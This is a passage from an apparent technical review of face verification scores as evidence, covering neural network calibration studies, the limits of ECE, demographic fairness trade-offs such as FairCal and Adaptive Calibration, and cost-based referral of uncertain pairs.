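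In one study, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs. For the pair with the most support, 30 chose "strong support for same person". On a scale from a British and Irish forensic association, "strong support" means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, but the ratio for this pair was only about 27. In two ENFSI tests, the highest ratio was about 50, and 93 per cent of the examiners who judged that pair chose a phrase that meant a higher ratio. Other proficiency tests gave ratios of up to 506.

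These ratios are for difficult test pairs, and easier casework could justify higher ones. They also pool many examiners. Morrison (2025) criticised an earlier firearms study by Aggadi and colleagues for this, since a pooled ratio may not fit the examiner who testifies. Aggadi and colleagues answer that they were testing the phrases, not individual examiners. For that purpose, the gap matters even if the true ratios are several times higher.

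The UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance is more cautious than the older scales. The Regulator uses "much more probable" for ratios of 100 to 1,000 and considers higher ratios unlikely where data are limited. In the town of 20,000 adults, with no other evidence against the suspect, a ratio of 1,000 would still leave the probability of a match below 5 per cent.

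## Whether neural classifiers are calibrated as trained

A border guard who reads a sigmoid output as a probability, or a forensic scientist who turns its logit into a likelihood ratio, needs a calibration map unless the network is already calibrated after training. Researchers have measured the calibration of trained networks since 2005, almost always on tasks other than face verification. They first found that small networks were well calibrated, then that deep networks were overconfident, and recently that some of the most accurate networks were underconfident.

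### Small networks in 2005

*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, including letter recognition, medical data and measurements from a particle accelerator. The neural networks ended in a single sigmoid unit and were trained on 4,000 cases per problem. The test sets held 4,366 to 35,222 further cases.

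With the outputs sorted into ten bins, the networks' reliability diagrams closely followed the diagonal. A calibration map seemed to help on only one of the eight problems, and on average the maps made the networks' probabilities slightly worse. Platt scaling, for example, fitted badly near 0 and 1 and pushed good outputs towards the middle. Other methods did much worse on the same data, so the networks' good results weren't just due to easy problems. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave too few outputs near 0 and 1, and naive Bayes, which treats every measurement as independent evidence, gave too many.

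The diagrams show the networks at their best, though, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes for each problem and showed the one with the best calibration before or after applying a map. An earlier conference abstract, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005), mentions 2,000 models per problem across all the methods. In a separate comparison, they chose models by their performance on 1,000 held-out cases, and networks with no map applied were still among the best. So a developer could expect usable probabilities after trying many small networks and keeping a good one, but had less assurance after training only one.

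### Deep image networks in 2017

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for the much larger networks then in use. They measured ECE with 15 bins on new cases.

| Task | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 categories | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% |
| Small photographs, 10 categories | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% |
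| Small photographs, 10 categories | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% |
| House numbers, 10 digits | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% |
| Sentences with positive or negative sentiment | TreeLSTM | 6.63% |

To look for causes, Guo and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time. With 64 filters in each layer, ECE grew substantially as they added layers, and with 14 layers it grew as they added filters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of a 110-layer network, even well past the point where accuracy was best. Developers at the time used very little weight decay because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary.

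The paper says it "cannot claim causality" for these patterns. Its findings also don't cleanly reverse the 2005 result, because most of the tasks had many categories and the inputs were images or text. But the network's ECE was still 6.63 per cent on the sentiment task, which had only two possible answers.

### Why the logits keep growing

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become miscalibrated because their outputs drift towards 0 and 1 once they classify nearly all their training cases correctly. Suppose a face network gets every training pair right, with a logit of z for genuine pairs and −z for impostor pairs. The loss on each pair is then ln(1 + e^(−z)), which shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero. Suppose also that the logits for pairs of new people are just as large, but have the wrong sign for 5 per cent of genuine pairs and 5 per cent of impostor pairs. The loss on a pair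 with the wrong sign is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to z when z is large.

| z | Confidence | Share right on new pairs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.0003 | 0.400 |

The loss on new pairs is lowest at a logit of 2.94, where confidence equals accuracy. Training does not use those pairs, so it continues to raise the logit towards 8 and beyond. Accuracy stays at 95 per cent throughout, so a developer who tracks only accuracy has no reason to stop training.

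Weight decay limits this growth. If the penalty in the example amounts to 0.005z² per pair, the sum of loss and penalty is lowest at a logit of about 3.4, which gives an output of 0.97. Greater depth and width encourage the growth by making it easier to fit every training case.

Guo and colleagues observed a training run in which a network's probabilities got worse while its decisions improved. The network had 110 layers and was learning to sort images into 100 categories. After a scheduled cut in the size of the training steps, its loss on new images began to rise. Over the same period, its error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

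An experiment in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) supports the idea that overconfidence comes from the gap between training data and new data. The paper examines networks that estimate a scene's shape from photographs and attach a confidence to every pixel. When the researchers trained the confidence part to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on held-out ones, and longer training didn't help. The task isn't classification, so the result only partly matches Guo and colleagues' mechanism. Bai and colleagues prove that limited data alone makes logistic regression overconfident, even without perfect accuracy on the training cases.

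Błasiok and colleagues use the same gap to explain why older and newer networks differ in calibration. The image networks of 2017 fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Developers often train newer networks on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, so lowering one also lowers the other.

### Newer designs in 2021

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether calibration was still getting worse as accuracy improved. They measured 180 models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, and found no such general trend. Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the convolutions (sliding filters) of older image networks.

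Model size affected calibration less than Guo and colleagues' results suggested. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated but considerably more accurate. For example, the larger of two ViT models had an error rate of 11.8 per cent and an ECE of 1.7 per cent, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4 per cent and an ECE of 1.0 per cent. Changing the size of a model from an older family never made it as accurate and well calibrated as a ViT.

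The amount of data in the first stage of training (pretraining) didn't explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 per cent. Data volume could still matter, though, because every version finished its training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, and that final stage may determine the confidence.

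Minderer and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that architecture is a major cause of differences in calibration, though they only speculate about the role of convolutions. They compared finished models from different laboratories, which differ in much besides architecture.

One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was also the only family whose developers had used label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets. In a yes-or-no task with smoothing of 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. If a share η of the pairs with some input are genuine, the output with the lowest loss is

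p = 0.9η + 0.05,

so a network that is certain and always right should output 0.95, with a logit of 2.94. The logits no longer have a reason to grow without limit, but the outputs now aim at the wrong numbers. When Minderer and colleagues trained one network with several amounts of smoothing and then applied temperature scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE.

### Underconfidence in 2025 and mixed results elsewhere

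Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison with three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and three older ones. On ImageNet the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and their outputs were too low. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 9.4 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent and 3.8 per cent for a ViT. If ConvNeXt's outputs were too low throughout, its average confidence was about 77 per cent. Temperature scaling easily corrected most of this error, reducing the ECE to 1.6 per cent for ConvNeXt and 2.1 per cent for the ViT.

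Hekler and colleagues list the design, the pretraining data and heavy regularisation as possible causes, but didn't test them separately. There is reason to suspect regularisation, because Minderer and colleagues found that label smoothing, a form of regularisation, produces this kind of error.

The pattern also didn't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on four medical image datasets. Two of the datasets had yes-or-no labels, one with 780 breast ultrasound images and the other with 5,586 chest X-rays of children. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, ViT and BEiT. A hospital therefore can't rely on the ImageNet ranking to choose a network that will give good probabilities, and a face recognition developer has no better reason to rely on it.

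Studies of models that combine images and text have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, which answer questions about pictures. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) found underconfidence in CLIP and SigLIP, which compare an image with a caption much as a face system compares two embeddings. Probabilities computed from their raw similarities were nearly uniform across the categories.

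Scale alone can produce this. If an image has a cosine of 0.3 with the right caption and 0.2 with the only alternative, applying a sigmoid to the difference gives the right caption a probability of 0.52. Multiplying the cosines by 100 first gives 0.99995. Minderer and colleagues had judged CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, so whether such a model appears calibrated depends on how one converts its similarities into probabilities.

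The broadest recent evidence on yes-or-no image tasks is the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, where most calibration methods improved on the uncalibrated network in 13 experiments. The result contradicts the 2005 finding that networks don't need a calibration map, though the number of experiments is small.

### How far to trust ECE

Nearly all the figures since 2017 are expected calibration errors (ECEs), which depend on the number of bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose 500 pairs have an output of 0.85 and 95 per cent of them match, while another 500 have an output of 0.95 and 85 per cent match. In a single bin, the average output and the match rate are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each output, the gap is 0.1 in both bins, and so is the ECE. Dogah cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration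 for this reason.

Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because a match rate based on few pairs differs from the true one by chance. For a perfectly calibrated system with n pairs in a bin and a true match rate a, the average gap is roughly

0.8 √(a(1 − a)/n).

If a perfectly calibrated network gave outputs close to 0.9 for all of 10,000 pairs, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) would still be about 0.008 with 10 bins, 0.024 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000.

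Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller for more accurate models, since a(1 − a) shrinks as accuracy a approaches 1, and this can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a set of ResNets after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Their main results use 100 equally full bins for 40,000 images, or 400 images per bin. In a bin where 90 per cent of answers are right, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.012, so the two ViT models' ECEs of 0.010 and 0.017 are hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. The difference between 4.85 and 16.53 per cent in Guo and colleagues' results is far too large to come from binning. Minderer and colleagues also found similar relationships between model families with the Brier score and cross-entropy, which need no bins.

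ECE can also change sharply when the outputs change only slightly. Suppose half of all pairs are genuine and a network outputs 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.501 for genuine pairs and 0.499 for impostors, the exact calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499. The smooth calibration error that Błasiok and colleagues use rises only to about 0.0005. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) tested another alternative on nine image networks and found it stable across bin choices, while the usual measures varied much more.

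ECE's most serious weakness for face verification is that it is always low for an overconfident network with a low error rate. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate. Guo and colleagues' house-number network was wrong only 1.98 per cent of the time, which largely explains its ECE of 0.44 per cent. If a face network outputs 0.999 for pairs of which 99 per cent match, the gap between its output and the match rate is only 0.009. Yet one in 100 of those pairs is an impostor pair, ten times as many as the output implies, and a likelihood ratio computed from the output would be ten times too high.

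### From the top category to a single sigmoid unit

Guo, Minderer, Hekler and their colleagues all tested top-label calibration, which means that the network's confidence in its first choice matches how often that choice is correct. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, top-label calibration is a strictly weaker condition than calibration of the match probability.

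Suppose a face network outputs 0.9 for 1,000 pairs, of which 800 match, and 0.1 for another 1,000, of which none match. Its confidence is 0.9 in all 2,000 decisions, and 1,800 of them are right, so its top-label ECE is zero. But as probabilities of a match, both outputs are too high by 0.1, and the two errors cancel in the top-label ECE. This bias is likely when the share of genuine pairs differs between training and testing, because the difference shifts every logit in the same direction.

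Lane points out that with two classes, the calibration curve for one is enough, since the curve for the other is its mirror image. A test of a sigmoid comparator should therefore plot the share of matches against the output over the whole range from 0 to 1. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana did this in 2005, but most later studies of deep networks didn't. Readers can't tell from the overconfidence reported in those studies whether a face network's low outputs, its high outputs or both would be wrong.

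### When the images change

A network that is calibrated on familiar images may not stay calibrated when the camera or lighting changes, which is one form of distribution shift. The standard early study is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both get worse under shift, and that methods which improve calibration on familiar data don't necessarily help on shifted data. Tao and colleagues add that the decline affected even techniques designed to measure uncertainty, such as averaging the outputs of several networks trained separately.

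Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline on ImageNet-C, which consists of the test images with blur, pixelation and other damage added at five levels of severity. The decline was slower for ViT and MLP-Mixer, and for larger models in most families. They also found that the families with the best calibration on clean images tended to remain the best calibrated on shifted ones. This doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who compared ways of improving calibration rather than network designs.

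Hekler and colleagues found that for the newer, underconfident networks, ECE fell as the damage increased. On a freshly collected set of ordinary ImageNet-style photographs, it fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. They attribute this to shift raising confidence relative to accuracy in all networks, which brings underconfident ones closer to calibration. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in their label-smoothed family and argued that the bias in such models suits a certain amount of shift and doesn't make them better calibrated in general.

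Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this offset. On ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE above its uncorrected value by 1.8 points at the fourth level of damage and 3.4 at the fifth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks for satellite images. At the strongest shift tested, temperature scaling raised ECE by 5.8 points for DOFA-Base and 3.9 for Panopticon, but lowered it by 2.5 for OLMo-Base. Averaging several networks lowered OLMo-Base's ECE by 18.2 points. A calibration map fitted to sharp passport photographs might likewise help or harm on dim border images.

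### The evidence from faces

Very little of this research concerns face verification, and the face studies mostly test a different object. Salvador and colleagues obtain match probabilities by fitting a map to cosines. The low ECEs that Neto and colleagues report are for probabilities computed from fitted score distributions. *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* (2022) also starts from the cosine s, and adjusts the angle between the embeddings with two numbers, w and b:

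s′ = cos(w · arccos(s) + b).

These studies show that face scores can yield fairly good probabilities after calibration, but not whether the sigmoid output of a twin network like the one in *DeepFace* is calibrated when training ends.

The mechanism behind the 2017 results gives some reason to expect overconfidence in face verification. A twin network may keep training on pairs of faces after it can separate them almost perfectly, and it is then used on people who were not in the training data. If it classifies 99.9 per cent of training pairs correctly but only 99 per cent of new pairs, outputs calibrated to the training pairs understate the error rate on new pairs by a factor of ten. Label smoothing or strong weight decay could cancel this overconfidence or turn it into underconfidence, and a vendor's customer usually doesn't know which of them the developer used.

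## Whether one score means the same for every group of people

A system can be perfectly calibrated over all pairs and still give wrong probabilities for every group of people in the test. In the invented test below, each pair shows people from either group A or group B.

| Output | Pairs in each group | Matches in group A | Matches in group B | Match rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 0.80 |
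| 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.1 within each group but zero overall, because the two groups' errors cancel. At an output of 0.8, 10 per cent of group A's pairs and 30 per cent of group B's are impostor pairs.

Salvador and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They fitted one beta calibration map to the cosines of a FaceNet network on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a set of about 24,000 pairs in four ethnic groups. To measure the error without bins, they sorted the pairs by output, kept running totals of the outputs and of the matches, and divided the largest gap between the totals by the number of pairs. The error was 0.8 per cent overall, but 12.1 per cent for white people, 6.2 per cent for Black people, 5.7 per cent for Asian people and 1.5 per cent for Indian people. It was largest for white people because the network was better than average at telling them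 apart, which a single map couldn't reflect.

### Three conditions

Calibration within groups means that

P(match | output = p, group = g) = p, for every output p and every group g.

The other two conditions concern decisions at a shared threshold. Equal false match rates mean that the system accepts the same share of impostor pairs in every group, and equal false non-match rates mean that it rejects the same share of genuine pairs in every group.

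The invented system fails all three. Each group has 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 100 of group A's impostor pairs and rejects 100 of its genuine pairs, so both error rates are 10 per cent. For group B, both rates are 30 per cent.

### How much the error rates differ

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition algorithms found that false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by factors below 3. With good-quality application photos, false match rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern, which suggests that the faces in the training data are part of the cause.

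A hundredfold difference in false match rates changes the strength of the evidence by about the same factor. Suppose an algorithm misses 1 per cent of genuine pairs in each of two groups, but its false match rate is one in a million in the first group and one in 10,000 in the second. A "match" then has a likelihood ratio of 990,000 in the first group and 9,900 in the second.

NIST later summarised the differences by dividing the worst-off group's error rate by the geometric mean over all groups, so 1 means that all groups have the same rate. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* (2022), this ratio ran from about 6 to over 300 for false matches and was nearly always between 1 and 2 for missed matches. One developer, Corsight, announced that its false match rates were equal for the Black and white test groups, among both men and women, but its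 ratio was 20.6. Error rates can therefore be equal for a few groups and much higher for another.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups persist in NIST's latest results. But they vary a lot between products. In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, NIST saw more false matches for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

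Research papers can understate the differences between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that most papers measure accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, although a deployed system needs a single threshold for everyone.

### FairCal: one map per cluster

Fitting one increasing map to everybody's scores can't reduce these differences, because it leaves every decision unchanged. FairCal, a method by Salvador and colleagues, instead uses a different map for each region of the embedding space and needs no information about anyone's ethnicity.

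The developer uses K-means clustering on the embeddings of the calibration photographs to sort them into 100 clusters of similar faces. For each cluster, the developer fits a beta calibration map to all the pairs with at least one photograph in it. A new pair whose photographs fall into the same cluster gets its probability from that cluster's map. If they fall into two clusters, the system averages the two maps' probabilities, giving more weight to the cluster with more calibration pairs. Some clusters were easy to describe, such as Indian men with moustaches or white women with blond hair.

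At an overall false match rate of 5 per cent, the uncorrected system was 15 times as likely to falsely match Black people as white people. FairCal cut this to 1.2 times, while the best earlier correction of this kind cut it to 1.7 times. With the FaceNet network on RFW, the average calibration error over the four groups fell from 6.4 to 1.4 per cent. FairCal also improved accuracy. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the system accepted 24 per cent of genuine pairs, up from 18 per cent.

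However, a false match rate of 5 per cent is far too high for a border gate. At a rate of one in 1,000, FairCal reduced the average deviation of the groups' false match rates from the overall rate only from 0.10 to 0.09 percentage points on RFW. It also did little for a stronger network, ArcFace, reducing the average group calibration error only from 2.6 to 2.5 per cent on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), a set of about 890,000 pairs.

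### Adaptive Calibration: a map that changes gradually

A system that uses clusters can treat two similar faces differently if a boundary separates them. Brown and Russell avoid boundaries by making a pair's location an input to the calibration map. On RFW, they found that a single beta calibration map gave probabilities that were too high for Asian people and too low for white people. The groups' cosines overlapped so widely that they considered one adjustment per group insufficient.

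Their method, Adaptive Calibration, takes the cosine s and the midpoint of the two embeddings, m = (z₁ + z₂)/2, as inputs. It has three variants:

- The linear variant is a logistic regression on m and s.
- The density variant starts with Platt scaling on s and adds a correction. The correction is a weighted sum of m, s and the average distance from m to the 20 nearest midpoints in a reference set of calibration pairs, which shows how sparsely populated the region is.
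- The neural variant is a small network with 1,024 hidden units. It uses s and the midpoint rescaled to length 1.

Group labels are not used to fit or apply any of them. The theory behind the method is that if a person's group can be determined from the inputs, the true probability of a match given those inputs is automatically calibrated within that group. A fitted map only approximates that probability, and it may not be possible to determine the group from the midpoint.

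Brown and Russell tested the variants on RFW, BFW and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older set with only 6,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs that the system, using a 100-layer ArcFace network, accepts at an overall false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Method | RFW | BFW | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cosine | 61.7 | 87.8 | 62.9 |
| FairCal | 65.9 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
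| Linear variant | 63.7 | 87.0 | 69.8 |
| Density variant | 64.9 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Neural variant | 60.7 | 87.1 | 44.7 |

The neural variant did much worse than the uncorrected cosine on LFW, probably because it has over 527,000 weights and LFW has only about 5,400 pairs for fitting them. The LFW comparison is rough, though, because each test round has only 300 impostor pairs. A false match rate of one in 1,000 then allows only 0.3 false matches, so a single look-alike can shift the result considerably. FairCal was the best on RFW and tied for the best on BFW.

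The new method appears to produce better probabilities. In seven of nine combinations of network and data set, one of its variants had the lowest, and so best, Brier score for the worst-off group. The linear variant averaged 0.067 on this measure, compared with 0.073 for FairCal. In five of the nine combinations, the linear variant also ranked pairs more accurately for every group, so it didn't achieve fairness there by making the system worse for some people.

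The linear variant does not always improve accuracy. On LFW, with one ArcFace network and an older set of embeddings, it raised accuracy from 81.7 to 84.7 per cent. With a similar network and properly aligned photographs, it made practically no difference, because the plain cosine was already right 98.8 per cent of the time. A local map can also harm groups with little calibration data. When Brown and Russell kept only 5 per cent of the African calibration pairs in RFW, the linear variant's Brier score for that group worsened from 0.066 to 0.077, while Platt scaling stayed at 0.075.

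### Why the three conditions conflict

If groups have different base rates, calibration within each group generally rules out equal error rates across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for average outputs in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Equal error rates here mean that impostor pairs get the same average output in every group, and that genuine pairs do too. Both conditions can hold together with calibration within groups only if perfect prediction is possible or the base rates are equal. They also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, then prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

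A short proof follows from a relation that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, use. Let π be a group's base rate, a the average output for its impostor pairs, and b the average shortfall from 1 for its genuine pairs. If the outputs are calibrated, their average over the whole group is π, so

π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a = π, and therefore b = a(1 − π)/π.

Suppose a network's scores are calibrated in each of two groups, and pairs of photos of different people get an average score of 0.05 in both. If half of the pairs in the first group show the same person, those matching pairs have an average score of 0.95. If only a tenth of the pairs in the second group match, their average score is 0.55. When the share of matching pairs differs between groups, the groups can have the same average scores for both matching and non-matching pairs only if every matching pair scores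 1 and every non-matching pair scores 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for decisions at a threshold. The work concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, for which the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. In the terms of face verification, with V for the share of declared matches that are right, the formula is

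FMR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − V)/V] × (1 − FNMR).

If V, the share of declared matches that are genuine, is the same in two groups with different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ between them. Suppose V is 99.999 per cent and the false non-match rate is 1 per cent in both groups. The false match rate is then about one in 1,000 in a group with 99 genuine travellers for every impostor, and about one in 100 in a group with 999.

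Calibration within groups does not require V to be equal across groups, so it can sometimes be combined with equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that a score calibrated within groups can sometimes give equal error rates at one shared threshold, if the data are informative enough. For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and both have a false match rate of 0.1 per cent and a false non-match rate of 1 per cent. A "match" then has a likelihood ratio of 990. The system could output 0.991 for every accepted pair in the first group and 0.999 in the second, and 0.001 and 0.010 for the rejected pairs. These outputs are calibrated within groups, and a threshold of 0.9 gives both groups the same error rates. But the system needs to know the group to choose the output, and this simple version no longer distinguishes a borderline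 match from a clear one. V still differs between the groups, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

### Benchmarks with equal shares of genuine pairs

RFW has one impostor pair for every genuine pair. If this holds within each ethnic group, the base rates are equal and the theorem doesn't rule out meeting all three conditions on RFW, although Salvador and colleagues cite it as their reason for pursuing only two.

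Equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates, even when scores are calibrated within each group. In the invented test, both groups have a base rate of 0.5. Separate maps would change group A's outputs to 0.9 and 0.1 and group B's to 0.7 and 0.3, which are calibrated within groups. At a threshold of 0.5, however, both error rates would still be 10 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, because the network is less accurate for group B.

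Pleiss and colleagues describe a method that equalises the average errors without improving the network. It replaces the outputs for randomly chosen pairs in the better-served group with the base rate. Here, impostor pairs have an average output of 0.18 in group A and 0.42 in group B. To raise group A's average to 0.42, the system would have to output the base rate of 0.5 for three quarters of that group's pairs, regardless of the photographs. Few operators would accept that, and Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfactory.

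Groups with equal base rates in a benchmark may have different base rates in deployment. If impostors at a border disproportionately carry passports from certain countries, for example, the base rates there will differ between groups, and the theorem applies again.

### Using group labels at the moment of decision

A system that knows a person's group can use a map or threshold fitted for that group. Salvador and colleagues tested this as an ideal case, using ArcFace on BFW. Maps based on the true group labels cut the average group calibration error to 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for FairCal. Supporters can also argue that a person's group may affect the decision even if the software ignores it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if 0.8 means 90 per cent for one group and 70 per cent for another, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat the groups differently. Reich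 and Vijaykumar add that withholding information can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In their lending example, their method gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan than leaving out sensitive data did, and the lender earned more.

Salvador and colleagues give several reasons against using labels. Ethnicity doesn't divide neatly into categories, labels are expensive to collect, and privacy or discrimination rules may forbid their use. A gate would also need a way to get each traveller's label. If software guesses it from the face, a wrong guess leads to the wrong threshold, and if travellers state it themselves, an impostor can choose the group with the most lenient threshold.

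Separate thresholds can also shift unfairness from one error to the other. In Brown and Russell's tests with the 100-layer ArcFace network on RFW, at an overall false match rate of 1 per cent, separate thresholds narrowed the gap between groups in false matches from 1.8 to 1.3 percentage points but doubled the gap in missed matches from 8 to 16 points. This happens because a group with many false matches gets a stricter threshold, which rejects more of its genuine pairs. The linear variant of Adaptive Calibration, which uses no labels, narrowed both gaps slightly, to 1.6 and 6.7 points.

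On this evidence, using group labels at the gate is hard to justify where false rejections matter, but testers still need them. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, calls for reporting how both error rates differ between groups, though according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) it doesn't prescribe a single measure of fairness. Testers can collect labels from volunteers, so travellers don't have to supply them.

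## Whether a middling or near-zero output means doubt

If a sigmoid output is calibrated, 0.02 means that two in 100 such pairs match, so "no match" is the right answer 98 times in 100. People can mistake the output for a sign of uncertainty because the number is small. Uncertainty is greatest at 0.5, where "match" and "no match" are equally likely to be right.

### Zero on different scales

A sigmoid output near 0 means a confident "no match", but a logit near 0 means an even chance, because it corresponds to an output near 0.5. An output of 0.02, for example, has a logit of −3.9.

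A cosine near 0 is normally a clear "no match" because the threshold is usually well above 0, but there are exceptions. *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* gives thresholds for four networks on IJB-C, a large set of photographs and videos taken in uncontrolled conditions. The thresholds range from −0.20 to 0.15 at a false match rate of 1 per cent, and from 0.02 to 0.28 at a rate of one in 10,000. For the 34-layer network, a cosine of 0 counts as a match at the 1 per cent rate and falls just below the threshold at the stricter rate.

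Some software reports the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so 0 means identical embeddings. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) mentions a network whose threshold is a distance of about 0.2, or a cosine of about 0.8.

A sigmoid output near 0 can still leave doubt if the base rate differs from the one in the calibration set. Suppose a developer calibrated a network on equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, and it is then used at a border gate where 99 in 100 travellers are who they claim to be. An output of 0.02 means the odds of a match are 0.0204 in the calibration set and 0.0204 × 99 = 2.02 at the gate, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

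### When to refer a pair

An operator who can send a pair to a human examiner has a third choice besides "match" and "no match", called the reject option. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) analysed this option for machines that read damaged or badly printed characters. The machine should take whichever action has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a false match costs 100, a false non-match costs 10 and a referral costs 1, including the cost of any mistakes the examiner makes. For a pair with match probability p, the expected costs are

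match: 100(1 − p); no match: 10p; referral: 1.

The expected loss from answering "match" is 100(1 − p), which is no greater than the loss of 1 from a referral when p ≥ 0.99. The expected loss from answering "no match" is 10p, which is no greater than 1 when p ≤ 0.1. The operator should refer every case in between.

| Match probability | Cost of "match" | Cost of "no match" | Cost of referral | Best action |
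|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | No match |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Match |

The zone of doubt runs from 0.1 to 0.99, so it isn't centred on 0.5. Without referrals, the operator would switch from "no match" to "match" at 0.91, where both decisions have an expected cost of 9.1. A referral that costs more than 9.1 is never worthwhile. The costs also determine whether a near-zero output should be referred. A detective who puts the cost of missing a murderer at 1,000 should refer everything between 0.001 and 0.99, including an output of 0.02.

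The idea that doubt centres on 0.5 comes from the special case in which both errors carry the same loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if each error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the referral zone runs from c to 1 − c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that Chow's better-known 1970 paper considered only the equal-loss case.

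Many operators can't put a number on the harm from a false match, but Franc and colleagues show that they can still choose which cases to refer. An operator can either set the highest acceptable error rate among the decided cases and refer as few as possible, or set the share of cases to decide and make as few errors as possible. The solution to both problems has the same form as when the harm is known, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and refer those above a limit. A border post with enough staff to check 2 per cent of travellers can therefore refer the riskiest 2 per cent.

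The zone moves along the cosine scale when the base rate changes. In the earlier hypothetical system, impostor and genuine cosines follow bell curves with means of 0 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With costs of 100, 10 and 1, the zone's limits are as follows.

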